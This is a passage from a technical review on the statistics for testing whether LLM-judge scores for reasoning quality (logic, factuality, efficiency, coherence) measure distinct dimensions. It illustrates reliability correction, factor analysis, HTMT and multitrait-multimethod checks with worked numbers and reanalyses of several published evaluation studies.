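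Commonsense therefore seems to combine everyday facts with the ability to notice when they apply. A separate score for it may still help developers choose a fix, but it overlaps by definition with factual support and logical soundness.

There is little direct evidence that commonsense scores behave differently from factual ones. People who applied Ye and colleagues' rubrics agreed more closely about commonsense than about factuality, but that could be because the factuality rubric requires citations. REVEAL uses commonsense questions, but Lee and Hockenmaier use it to compare source support with step validity, with no separate commonsense score. A better test would score pairs of responses like (a) and (b), one with a false everyday claim and the other with an everyday claim missing, to find out which scores fall.

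## Which statistics show whether two axes measure different things?

Pairs of responses like (a) and (b) can show whether a grader reacts to one fault at a time. Researchers need many scores to find out whether two axes overlap in ordinary model responses, and they usually start by correlating the scores on the two axes.

Suppose a grader gives four responses 1, 2, 4 and 5 for logical soundness and 2, 1, 5 and 4 for factual support. Both averages are 3. The distances from the average are −2, −1, 1 and 2 for logic and −1, −2, 2 and 1 for facts. Multiplying each pair of distances and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Squaring the distances and adding them up gives 10 for each axis. The correlation is 8 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.8.

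The square of the correlation, 0.64, is the share of the variance in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The other 36% could be information about facts that the logic score lacks, or noise in the grading. Most of the methods below are meant to tell these apart.

### Unreliable scores hide overlap

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and personality tests, treats a score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, so it is 1 if there is no error and 0 if all the variance comes from error.

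Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied this theory to the grading of generated text. They estimated reliability in two ways. One is to score the same outputs twice and correlate the results. The other is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how well the parts of a test agree. In its simplest form, for k parts with an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

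Three logic scores that correlate at 0.95 with one another have an alpha of 2.85 ÷ 2.90 = 0.98.

Noise weakens correlations, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

If two scores correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ √0.365 = 0.99. The observed scores share 36% of their variance, but the true scores share about 99%.

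Agreement among the students who graded responses for *FLASK* was 0.424 on factuality and 0.500 on efficiency. If we treat these as the reliabilities of one student's scores, the scores for the two skills could not correlate above √(0.424 × 0.500) = 0.46, even if they measured the same skill.

*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) defines two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after this correction for error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things. The paper sets no universal cutoff, and it gives an example where even a low correlation misleads. One thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it, and each shows zero when the temperature is out of its range. Their readings correlate at only about 0.45, though both measure temperature. Two logic rubrics could likewise correlate weakly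 if one distinguished only among bad responses and the other only among good ones.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When a judge gives both scores in one reply, misreading a single line can lower both. Such shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. The corrected correlation can even exceed 1, the maximum possible value. It would be 1.11 if the reliability of 0.50 in the example were 0.40.

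### One matrix, four scores

Now suppose a grader gives every response three logic scores (for contradictions, missing steps and non sequiturs, say) and one factuality score, with these correlations:

| | Logic 1 | Logic 2 | Logic 3 | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Logic 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Logic 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Factuality | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

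Principal component analysis replaces the scores with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the total variance as one weighted sum can, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, on a scale where each original score contributes 1, so the eigenvalues for the four scores here add up to 4.

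Two of the components are differences among the logic scores. Because those scores nearly agree, each has an eigenvalue of only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The other two combine the logic scores as a block with factuality, and their eigenvalues solve

λ² − 3.9λ + 2.15 = 0,

which gives 3.24 and 0.66. The first component therefore holds 3.24 ÷ 4 = 81% of the variance.

A common rule is to keep only components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single score. Here the rule keeps one component, so a researcher might report that all four scores measure "reasoning quality".

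But that component explains 94% of the variance in each logic score and only 42% of the variance in factuality. The best prediction of factuality from all three logic scores explains 26%. If factuality has a reliability of 0.80, then 20% of its variance is noise, and the remaining 54% is reliable variance that the logic scores don't predict.

The first component looks dominant largely because three of the four scores are about logic. Suppose the grader adds two more factuality scores, which correlate at 0.95 with each other and with the existing one, and at 0.50 with the logic scores. The six eigenvalues are then 4.40, 1.40 and four of 0.05, so the rule keeps two components, even though the relation between logic and factuality hasn't changed. With one score per axis and a correlation of r between them, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the rule would merge the axes at any positive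 correlation, even 0.01.

A high alpha isn't evidence of a single dimension either. All four scores in the table together have an alpha of 0.91.

### Factor analysis

Principal components describe all the variance, including noise. Factor analysis instead assumes that a few latent factors make the scores rise and fall together, and that each score also has a unique part. A score's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings.

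One factor fits the four-score table perfectly. If each logic score has a loading of 0.975 and factuality has 0.513, the products of the loadings equal the observed correlations of 0.95 and 0.50. The factor leaves 74% of the variance in factuality unexplained. That remainder may be noise, real information about facts or both, and the analysis can't separate them with only one factuality score.

Factor analysis can tell one factor from two when there are six scores. With a single factor, the loadings of any two scores would have to multiply to 0.95 if the scores were on the same axis and to 0.50 if they were on different axes, which is impossible. Two factors fit exactly, with a correlation between them of 0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53. So separating two axes requires several scores for each.

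In exploratory factor analysis, any score may load on any factor, and the researcher decides how many factors to keep and what they mean. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which scores belong to which factor and checks whether that arrangement reproduces the correlations. To test whether two axes are distinct, the researcher can fit the confirmatory model once with the correlation between the factors free to vary, and again with it set to 1 (or a cutoff such as 0.90). If the restriction makes the fit clearly worse, the factors are distinct. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho, this test and the confidence interval for the factor correlation worked better than the alternatives.

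A factor model that fits well is, by itself, weak evidence that the axes measure different things. Xiao and colleagues found that a four-factor model fitted experts' ratings of summaries almost perfectly, yet two of the factors were highly correlated. With enough data, even a factor correlation of 0.97 can be below 1 by a statistically significant margin, though few users would gain anything from seeing both scores.

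The correlation between two factors can be overestimated when one score depends on both but the statistical model links it to only one. A score for arithmetic, for example, might depend on both logic and factual accuracy. Rönkkö and Cho simulated factors with a true correlation of 0.70. The average estimate rose to 0.82 when the model left out one such double dependence, and to 0.89 when it left out two.

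### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is a shortcut that needs only the correlation table. "Heterotrait" means between different traits, or axes, and "monotrait" means within one. The formula is

HTMT = average correlation between the axes ÷ √(average correlation within one axis × average correlation within the other).

For the six scores above, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.53. Researchers often treat a ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two axes are not distinct. The ratio can't be calculated for the four-score table, because factuality has no second score to correlate with the first.

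Rönkkö and Cho show that HTMT is a correlation corrected for unreliability, with the extra assumption that every score measures its axis equally well. HTMT can be too high when that assumption is false. Suppose each axis has three scores with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the true correlation between the axes is 0.80. The average correlation is 0.33 within each axis and 0.288 between them, so HTMT is 0.87, above the stricter cutoff. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) relax the assumption by using geometric means, which give the correct 0.80 in this example.

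*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines alpha, HTMT and a comparison of factor loadings in one index for each criterion that a judge scores. Alpha makes up half of the index, so a criterion with an alpha of 0.95 gets 0.5 out of 1 even if its scores are indistinguishable from those for another criterion. The separate figures are therefore more informative than the total.

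### Adding a second grader

If all the scores come from one grader, their correlations can't show whether axes overlap because of the responses or because of the grader. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore argued that researchers need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. When grading reasoning, the traits are axes and the methods can be graders.

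The table below shows invented correlations between scores that people and a judge gave the same responses. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and an asterisk marks a correlation between the people's and the judge's scores on the same axis.

| | People: logic | People: efficiency | People: facts | Judge: logic | Judge: efficiency | Judge: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: logic | (0.80) | | | | | |
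| People: efficiency | 0.35 | (0.75) | | | | |
| People: facts | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | |
| Judge: logic | 0.65* | 0.32 | 0.38 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge: efficiency | 0.30 | 0.55* | 0.20 | 0.70 | (0.88) | |
| Judge: facts | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.70* | 0.74 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks:

- The graders should agree about each axis, which is evidence of convergent validity. They do, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.70.
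- They should agree about one axis more than one grader's score for it correlates with the other grader's score for a different axis. The highest correlation of that kind is 0.38, so the table passes.
- Agreement about an axis should also exceed the correlations between different axes scored by the same grader. The people's scores pass, since their correlations go no higher than 0.40. The judge's scores fail: its logic scores correlate at 0.74 with its own factuality scores but at only 0.65 with the people's logic scores.
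- The same axes should be close together whoever does the grading. Logic and facts are the closest pair for both graders, and efficiency and facts are the furthest apart.

The last three checks concern discriminant validity. Together, the results suggest that the axes differ but that something about the judge raises the correlations between its scores on them. Campbell and Fiske call this method variance, and a halo effect is one source of it. A researcher who had only the judge's scores would see correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 and might wrongly attribute them to the responses themselves.

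Real data are often much worse. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as their reliabilities (0.82 and 0.80). But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. So although the ratings were reliable, there was almost no evidence that they measured courtesy.

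The graders also need to be reasonably independent. Two judges built on the same model may agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about the axis.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the four checks to correlations between latent factors, which removes noise and allows significance tests. More ambitious models, which estimate separate factors for traits and methods, often fail to produce a usable solution even on data simulated to suit them. The paper also describes a way to quantify the fourth check, which is to correlate one grader's list of correlations between axes with the other's. In the table, the lists are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.20 for people and 0.70, 0.74 and 0.60 for the judge. They correlate at 0.999, though this isn't strong evidence with only three pairs of axes. The judge's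 average is much higher than people's, at 0.68 compared with 0.32, because of the judge's method variance.

### Responses or models?

The same scores can give different correlations at the response level and the model level. Suppose three models answer many questions. Model A scores 1 or 3 for logic and 1 or 3 for facts, with all four combinations equally common. Model B's scores follow the same pattern with 2 and 4, and model C's with 3 and 5.

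Within each model, knowing a response's logic score doesn't help predict its facts score, so the correlation between the two is 0. The models' averages are 2, 3 and 4 on both axes, so the correlation between the averages is 1. If a researcher pools the responses from all three models, the correlation is 0.4.

All of these figures are correct. Someone choosing a model could rely on either average, but someone looking for faults in one model's responses would need both scores. The pooled figure is the hardest to interpret because it depends on how much the chosen models differ. It can also depend on how much the questions differ in difficulty, since a hard question may lower every score. Comparing several responses by one model to one question removes both influences.

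Model-level studies also have few data points. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix in which each data point is a model. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.69. Versions of the same model are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

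Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, had results from 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, too few models for a confirmatory factor analysis. They instead simulated tests of the same size in which the models had only one ability, and used the results as a baseline. They estimated each real model's ability in each of four large subjects and correlated these estimates with overall ability. The lowest of the four correlations was 0.81. In the simulations the lowest correlation averaged 0.82, so a correlation of 0.81 is little evidence of a partly separate skill.

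They also simulated models with separate abilities to measure how often their methods would detect the separation. The most sensitive method detected it in 79% of simulations when the abilities correlated at 0.8, but in only about a third when they correlated at 0.9. A study of this size that finds one factor therefore can't rule out two closely related ones. Here too, the result depended on the level of analysis. Questions did not cluster by subject, but models' rankings varied between subjects more than a single ability would predict.

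### When most answers are right

Correlations shrink when scores vary little. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. The reasoning is sound for 80 of the correct answers, and unsound for the other 15 and all five wrong answers. Every answer with sound reasoning is correct, but the correlation between sound reasoning and correctness is only 0.46. That is the highest correlation possible when 95 answers are correct and 80 have sound reasoning.

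A narrow range of scores also lowers reliability, even if the grader is just as accurate. Suppose a grader's errors have a variance of 0.25 on each axis. If the true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. If the responses are more alike and the true scores have a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.50. Two axes with a true correlation of 0.90 would have an observed correlation of 0.72 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

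Including more responses from the extremes has the opposite effect. The study of 25 models chose some responses to cover a wide range of scores, and it notes that this choice affected the agreement between people and judges on those responses.

### A high reliability coefficient does not belong to the judge

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that people can easily mistake a feature of the responses for a feature of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict for every item was known. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the items.

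Zhu then calculated KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no scores. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have received a similarly mediocre coefficient.

This happened because KR-20 depends on whether answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. In this set the tendency was weak, with an average correlation between items of 0.098. With ten items, the formula for alpha gives 10 × 0.098 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52. With 40 such items, it would give 0.81 even if the judge were no better.

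Zhu also simulated sets of answers with different amounts of variation in quality, keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 10% error rate on one set had a KR-20 of 0.451, and a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set had 0.457.

Errors can even raise the coefficient when they occur together. If the real judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But they tended to occur in the same answers, which made those answers look consistently better than they were and brought KR-20 back to 0.52. A halo effect could also raise the coefficient, so a high alpha may partly reflect the problem that a researcher hopes to rule out.

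The dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy can also be mistaken for the probability that the judge correctly passes or fails an answer. For verdicts with no errors, that probability is 1, but the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

The experiment covers one judge and, after exclusions, 13 questions. The confidence interval for the difference in KR-20 runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so judge error could still have a modest effect. The main argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If one judge grades everything with one prompt, nothing about the grader varies, so the scores alone can't show how much the grader contributed to them.

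Zhu recommends comparing verdicts with correct labels, or at least varying the wording of the judge's instructions. The error rates are more useful than KR-20 here. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Any reliability coefficient should be reported with the spread of the true scores. Likewise, the correction for unreliability should use reliabilities from the responses under study, not from another benchmark.

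### Overlap from formulas, and missing scores

Structural correlation can make two unrelated qualities look almost identical. Outcome efficiency, for example, gives every wrong answer a 0. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and among the correct ones, half score 0.6 and half score 1. The correlation between outcome efficiency and correctness is then 0.94. Correcting for unreliability won't remove this correlation, because it comes from the formula. The researcher has to take correctness out of the formula or compare efficiency only among correct answers.

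Missing scores cause a different problem. If the correlations in a table come from different questions, as *FLASK*'s would have to, it may be that no single set of responses could produce the whole table. A negative eigenvalue can reveal this, because it means a component has negative variance, which is impossible. For example, if the correlations among three skills are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the eigenvalues are 2.27, 1 and −0.27. Some programs adjust such a table to make it usable, but the adjustment can't recover how the skills relate in any one set of questions.

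Missing scores are easier to handle if they are missing at random, as when a researcher randomly picks three skills to score for each response. *FLASK* chooses the skills that matter most for each question, so its missing scores depend on the question's content. Filling the gaps with zeros would make the problem worse, because skills that are often missing together would seem to form a factor. Sharma and colleagues had a similar concern because some models' missing answers were concentrated in particular subjects, so their main analysis included only models that had answered at least 95% of the questions.

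### What evidence would settle the question?

To test whether logical soundness and factual support are statistically separable, researchers would need several scores for each axis, from at least two fairly independent graders, on responses that vary widely on both axes.

The results would support separability if the corrected correlation between the axes within individual AI models were clearly below 1, with a confidence interval that excluded values such as 0.90. Different graders' logic scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either grader's logic scores do with that grader's own factuality scores. A two-factor model should also fit a new set of responses better than a one-factor model.

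The gap between a response's two scores should also be repeatable. If both scores have equal variance and a reliability of 0.90, and they correlate at 0.80, the reliability of the gap is (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.50. If they correlated at 0.90, the gap's reliability would be 0, and a response that scored higher on logic than on facts would be no more likely than any other to do so when graded again.

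The results would count against separability if the corrected correlation were close to 1 with a narrow confidence interval, one factor fitted new responses as well as two, and the gaps did not repeat. After correction for noise, one grader's logic scores would then predict another grader's factuality scores about as well as they predicted that grader's logic scores. The finding would apply only to the level the researchers studied, because axes that are inseparable across models can still be unrelated within a single model.

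A raw correlation of 0.60 with unknown reliabilities would settle nothing, nor would one of 0.95 from a single judge.

Testing whether axes are causally separable also requires edited responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality in question and change after a minimal edit that alters it. Agreement between graders can't replace this test, because predictors that used only the surface form of responses matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.

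## How many distinct dimensions do the scores contain?

Four projects have scored models on several axes and published the correlations between the axes. Their estimates of how many dimensions the scores contain range from one to about three. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what did the scoring and in whether the researchers correlated scores for single responses or averages.

### Three scores that nearly agree, and a fourth that doesn't

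Pathak and colleagues tested nine open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the correct answer and a reasoning trace. In a single reply, it gave the trace four scores from 1 to 5:

- faithfulness, which here means internal consistency;
- coherence, or how clearly each step leads to the next;
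- utility, or whether each step helps and has the right calculation;
- factuality, or whether the statements are accurate and agree with the problem.

The researchers compared these scores across 54 combinations of a model and a benchmark, so the correlations are probably between average scores, not scores for single traces. Faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, but factuality's correlations with those three were only 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the scores form two groups, logical quality and factual grounding, and they call factuality "largely independent". That seems too strong for a correlation of 0.61. The part of the factuality score that the other three don't predict could also be noise, as in the invented example with three logic scores and one factuality score.

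Some of the agreement among the first three scores comes from the rubric. An unjustified leap lowers the faithfulness score and "missing connecting logic" lowers the coherence score, but these are nearly the same fault. Utility covers both repetition and calculation errors, so no score measures efficiency alone.

One published trace shows how a single fault can lower several scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, was asked how many pages Frank reads per day if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. It divided 249 by 3, got 83, and then kept repeating its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave the trace 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness, and 1 each for utility and coherence. Under the definitions used for the egg problem, the trace deserves a very low score for efficiency but a high one for logical soundness, since the repetition doesn't make the reasoning less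 valid.

The judge saw the correct answer, which may also have made the scores correlate. The prompt didn't tell the judge to ignore whether the model was right, so a wrong answer could have lowered all four scores.

Factuality may look more separate from the other scores than it is. Pathak and colleagues say that factual errors were rare because most of their benchmarks were arithmetic. That rarity alone could weaken factuality's correlations with the other scores. Including more questions that depend on knowledge would better test whether factuality is separate.

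Ten human annotators scored 500 traces on the same four axes, with one annotator per trace. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the judge's, pooled over all the axes. The annotators' and judge's scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time, compared with 52% for two graders picking scores at random. The paper doesn't report how the annotators' four scores correlated with one another, which would show whether people also see three of the axes as nearly the same.

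### Removing one axis at a time

Pathak and colleagues averaged the four scores and rescaled the result to a range of 0 to 100. Their Filtered Reasoning Score is this average for the 10% of traces in which a model was most confident, measured by the probabilities it gave to its least likely tokens. They then recalculated the score, leaving out one axis at a time.

| Axes in the score | Separation | Transfer |
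|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| Without faithfulness | 7.5 | 0.71 |
| Without coherence | 6.6 | 0.62 |
| Without utility | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| Without factuality | 9.5 | 0.75 |

"Separation" is the average gap in reasoning scores divided by the average gap in accuracy, calculated over pairs of models whose accuracy differs by at most 3 percentage points. "Transfer" is the rank correlation between models' scores on one benchmark and their average scores on the other five.

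Removing faithfulness changes almost nothing, so faithfulness adds little to the other three scores. Removing factuality changes separation the most, which fits with its lower correlations. But greater separation doesn't mean a better score. The researchers selected pairs with nearly equal accuracy, so almost any other score would show larger gaps than accuracy does, including random numbers with enough spread.

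They also ranked the models on each axis alone. The ranking by faithfulness had a correlation of 0.994 with the ranking by all four axes, compared with 0.861 for factuality. Both figures are inflated because each axis makes up a quarter of the total. The 0.994 is probably an average over the six benchmarks, since two rankings of nine models without ties can't have a rank correlation between 0.983 and 1.

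### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning scores

Two of the models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math, had the same accuracy of 63.6% on the competition problems in MATH-500. The distilled model had a Filtered Reasoning Score of 94.0, while Qwen2.5-Math had 77.5. This looks like strong evidence that reasoning quality is separate from correctness.

However, the accuracy and reasoning scores came from different traces. For accuracy, each model answered once, choosing the most probable next token at each step. For the reasoning score, each model wrote 16 varied traces per problem, and the judge saw a sample of those in which the model was most confident. In ordinary samples, the two models' accuracies were again similar (72.0% and 70.8%), but Qwen2.5-Math had the higher reasoning score, 79.5 against 74.8. The 16.5-point gap therefore shows that the distilled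 model reasoned better in the traces it was most confident about, but not that it usually reasoned better.

The same problem affects the comparison of all nine models. Ranking them by their published averages gives a correlation of only 0.15 between accuracy and the Filtered Reasoning Score. The correlation is 0.73 when both accuracy and reasoning scores come from ordinary samples, and 0.53 when both come from the most confident traces. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, but correctness and judged reasoning seem to overlap much more than the published averages suggest.

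Math-Shepherd, a trained step scorer, has a low correlation with the Filtered Reasoning Score for a similar reason. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.15 when Math-Shepherd scored all traces. It rose to 0.78 when Pathak and colleagues used Math-Shepherd's last-step scores for only the confident traces. So the two scorers agree fairly well when they grade the same kind of trace, although with nine models the 95% confidence interval for the higher correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Even GPT-4o-mini's own scores for ordinary traces have a correlation of only 0.45 with the Filtered Reasoning Score.

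The scorers treat repetition differently. Math-Shepherd ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first over all traces, because each repeated step is valid on its own. The Filtered Reasoning Score ranked that model eighth on the same benchmarks.

### Five scores that became one

In *Brittlebench*, the scores overlapped even more. GPT-5 graded traces by Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer and overall quality. Every pair of scores correlated at 0.9 or more. The overall score correlated with each of the others at 0.94 or more, so the researchers analysed only that one.

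All the traces came from one model, so differences between strong and weak models can't explain the overlap. Differences between the six benchmarks probably can't either, because they account for only about 18% of the variance in the overall score.

A few terrible traces could explain a high correlation between axes, though. On unaltered questions, the average overall score was about 89. Suppose 5% of traces fail completely and get about 40 on every axis, while the other 95% get about 92. Suppose each score also varies randomly and independently across axes, with a standard deviation of 3. The average is then 89 and any two axes correlate at 0.93, even though they are uncorrelated among the good traces. In that case, one score would be enough to find the failed traces, and the others might or might not help to tell good traces apart.

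The axes were also similar, since a trace that skips steps will usually be less clear and justify its answer less well. The result is a good reason to merge these scores, but none of the axes measured efficiency or factual support, so the result is no evidence of whether logical soundness is separate from either.

### Similar criteria, unexplained verdicts

Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users. A judge compares each model's response with a reference model's response. The researchers asked the judge for verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict. Each verdict had five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

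These criteria aren't specific to reasoning. None of them isolates logical soundness, and correctness also covers typos and following instructions. The rubric also links correctness and conciseness directly, through guidance to the judge that short answers typically score higher on both.

Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, yet the five criteria together often failed to predict the overall verdict.

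| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same level. If all six verdicts correlated at 0.93 with one another, the five criteria would leave only about 8% of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained.

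Feuer and colleagues calculated the unexplained shares from single judgments, predicting the overall verdict in each comparison of two responses from the five criterion verdicts. They don't state what they calculated the correlations from, but it was probably the average scores for whole models.

Averaging could produce both results. Suppose 20% of the variance in each verdict comes from the model's quality and the other 80% is noise unrelated across verdicts. Any two verdicts on a single comparison then correlate at 0.20, and the five criteria leave 89% of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained, about the same as for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Averaging over 500 questions nearly cancels the noise, so models' average scores on any two criteria correlate at 0.99. A linear formula based on the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the final rankings, which fits this explanation.

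The choice of models makes high correlations between averages even more likely. The published correlations came from a set that included OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and a version of GPT-4. Almost any criterion would rank those two in the same order, so the 0.93 figure is weak evidence that judges can't tell the criteria apart in a single response.

Two other statistics in the paper have similar problems. Most criteria had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.9, but the calculation treats all 500 questions as parts of one test. With that many parts, an average correlation of just 0.02 between questions gives an alpha of 0.91. The researchers also calculated the heterotrait-monotrait ratio from the absolute values of correlations, so negative correlations count as positive. With about a dozen models, even unrelated scores have an average absolute correlation of around 0.25. Pure noise would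 therefore give about the same average within criteria as between them, and the resulting ratio near 1 would look like complete overlap.

A formula with fixed weights would leave some variance unexplained even if a judge followed the rubric perfectly, because the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. Adding squared terms and interactions between criteria explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance.

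Unreadable replies are another possible cause, because the researchers counted a missing verdict as a tie. Depending on the setting, 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts were missing, compared with only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 26.2% is therefore easier to interpret than DeepSeek-R1-32B's more extreme figures.

Giving all the verdicts in one reply might have made them more alike. To test this, Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The models' ratings changed a lot, but the models' order stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring the criteria together didn't cause the problems they found. This is reasonable for the rankings, but models of very different quality can keep the same order even if the correlations between criteria within single responses change substantially.

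### Six formulas instead of one judge

Şenol and colleagues used a separate formula for each quality, so one judge's overall impression couldn't affect every score. They tested seven models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the small Phi-2, on 975 questions from four datasets. The six scores were:

- Correctness: the share of answers that are right.
- Consistency: how often a model's three attempts at a question give the same answer.
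- Robustness: how often the model is still right after a question changes its wording, counting only questions it got right originally.
- Local coherence: the share of neighbouring sentences that an entailment classifier doesn't label as contradictory.
- Efficiency: a combination of correctness and the number of tokens.
- Stability: how similar the three traces are in meaning.

Each model has one set of scores per dataset, which makes 28 observations. These are the correlations:

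| | Correctness | Consistency | Robustness | Local coherence | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.928 | | | | |
| Robustness | 0.627 | 0.634 | | | |
| Local coherence | −0.083 | −0.054 | −0.229 | | |
| Efficiency | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.566 | 0.001 | |
| Stability | 0.573 | 0.458 | 0.637 | −0.262 | 0.548 |

Ignoring signs, six of the 15 correlations are below 0.50. Five of those six involve local coherence.

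The high correlation between correctness and efficiency comes from the formula. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t be the response's length on a scale from 0 for the model's shortest response to 1 for its longest. Then

efficiency = 2 × c × (1 − t) ÷ (c + 1 − t).

If the answer is wrong, c is 0 and so is the efficiency score, however short the response. A right answer scores 1 if it is the shortest response, 0.67 if it is halfway along the scale and 0 if it is the longest.

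Wrong answers add nothing to a model's efficiency score, so dividing that score by the model's correctness score gives its average efficiency on the questions it got right. Doing this for all 28 observations lowers the correlation with correctness from 0.917 to about 0.08. Phi-2, the least accurate model overall, is then the most efficient, at 0.93 compared with 0.75 for DeepSeek-V3. So the published correlation is not evidence that accurate models are also efficient.

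Consistency has no such term in its formula, but it is still closely tied to correctness. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right, two attempts will agree at least 81% of the time. If it has a 30% chance and its wrong answers are scattered, two attempts might agree only 9% of the time. Şenol and colleagues attribute the correlation of 0.928 to the shared method for extracting answers. They had first compared whole responses, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as inconsistent. Comparing extracted answers fixed this but made the scores overlap more, so the dimensions had looked separate partly because of a scoring error.

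The researchers also calculated partial correlations, which estimate how two scores relate when correctness is held constant. The correlation between consistency and efficiency fell from 0.874 to 0.153, and that between robustness and efficiency fell from 0.566 to −0.029. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency therefore measure little more than one dimension in these data. Stability is partly separate, but it still has a partial correlation of about 0.4 with robustness, so models that keep their answers when a question is reworded may also write more similar traces.

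### Is local coherence distinct or just uninformative?

Şenol and colleagues interpret the low correlations for local coherence as evidence that it adds information, but the low correlations could also mean that its scores are mostly noise. A principal component analysis of their table is consistent with both explanations. The first two eigenvalues are about 3.8 and 1.1, none of the others is above 0.7, and the second component consists mostly of local coherence. A column of random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated with the other scores and add an eigenvalue of about 1.

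The score depends only on whether neighbouring sentences contradict each other, so all six responses to the egg problem would probably get full marks even from a perfect classifier. A one-sentence response automatically scores 1, even if it contains no reasoning. Phi-2 had the lowest correctness, 0.426, and the highest local coherence, 0.860. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows only that the classifier found no local contradiction.

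The classifier also seems to find contradictions that aren't there. DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% of the school-level problems in GSM8K correctly, but its coherence score on them was 0.680, so the classifier labelled 32% of neighbouring sentence pairs in an average response as contradictory. A model could hardly contradict itself that often and still get nine out of ten answers right, so many of these labels are probably mistakes.

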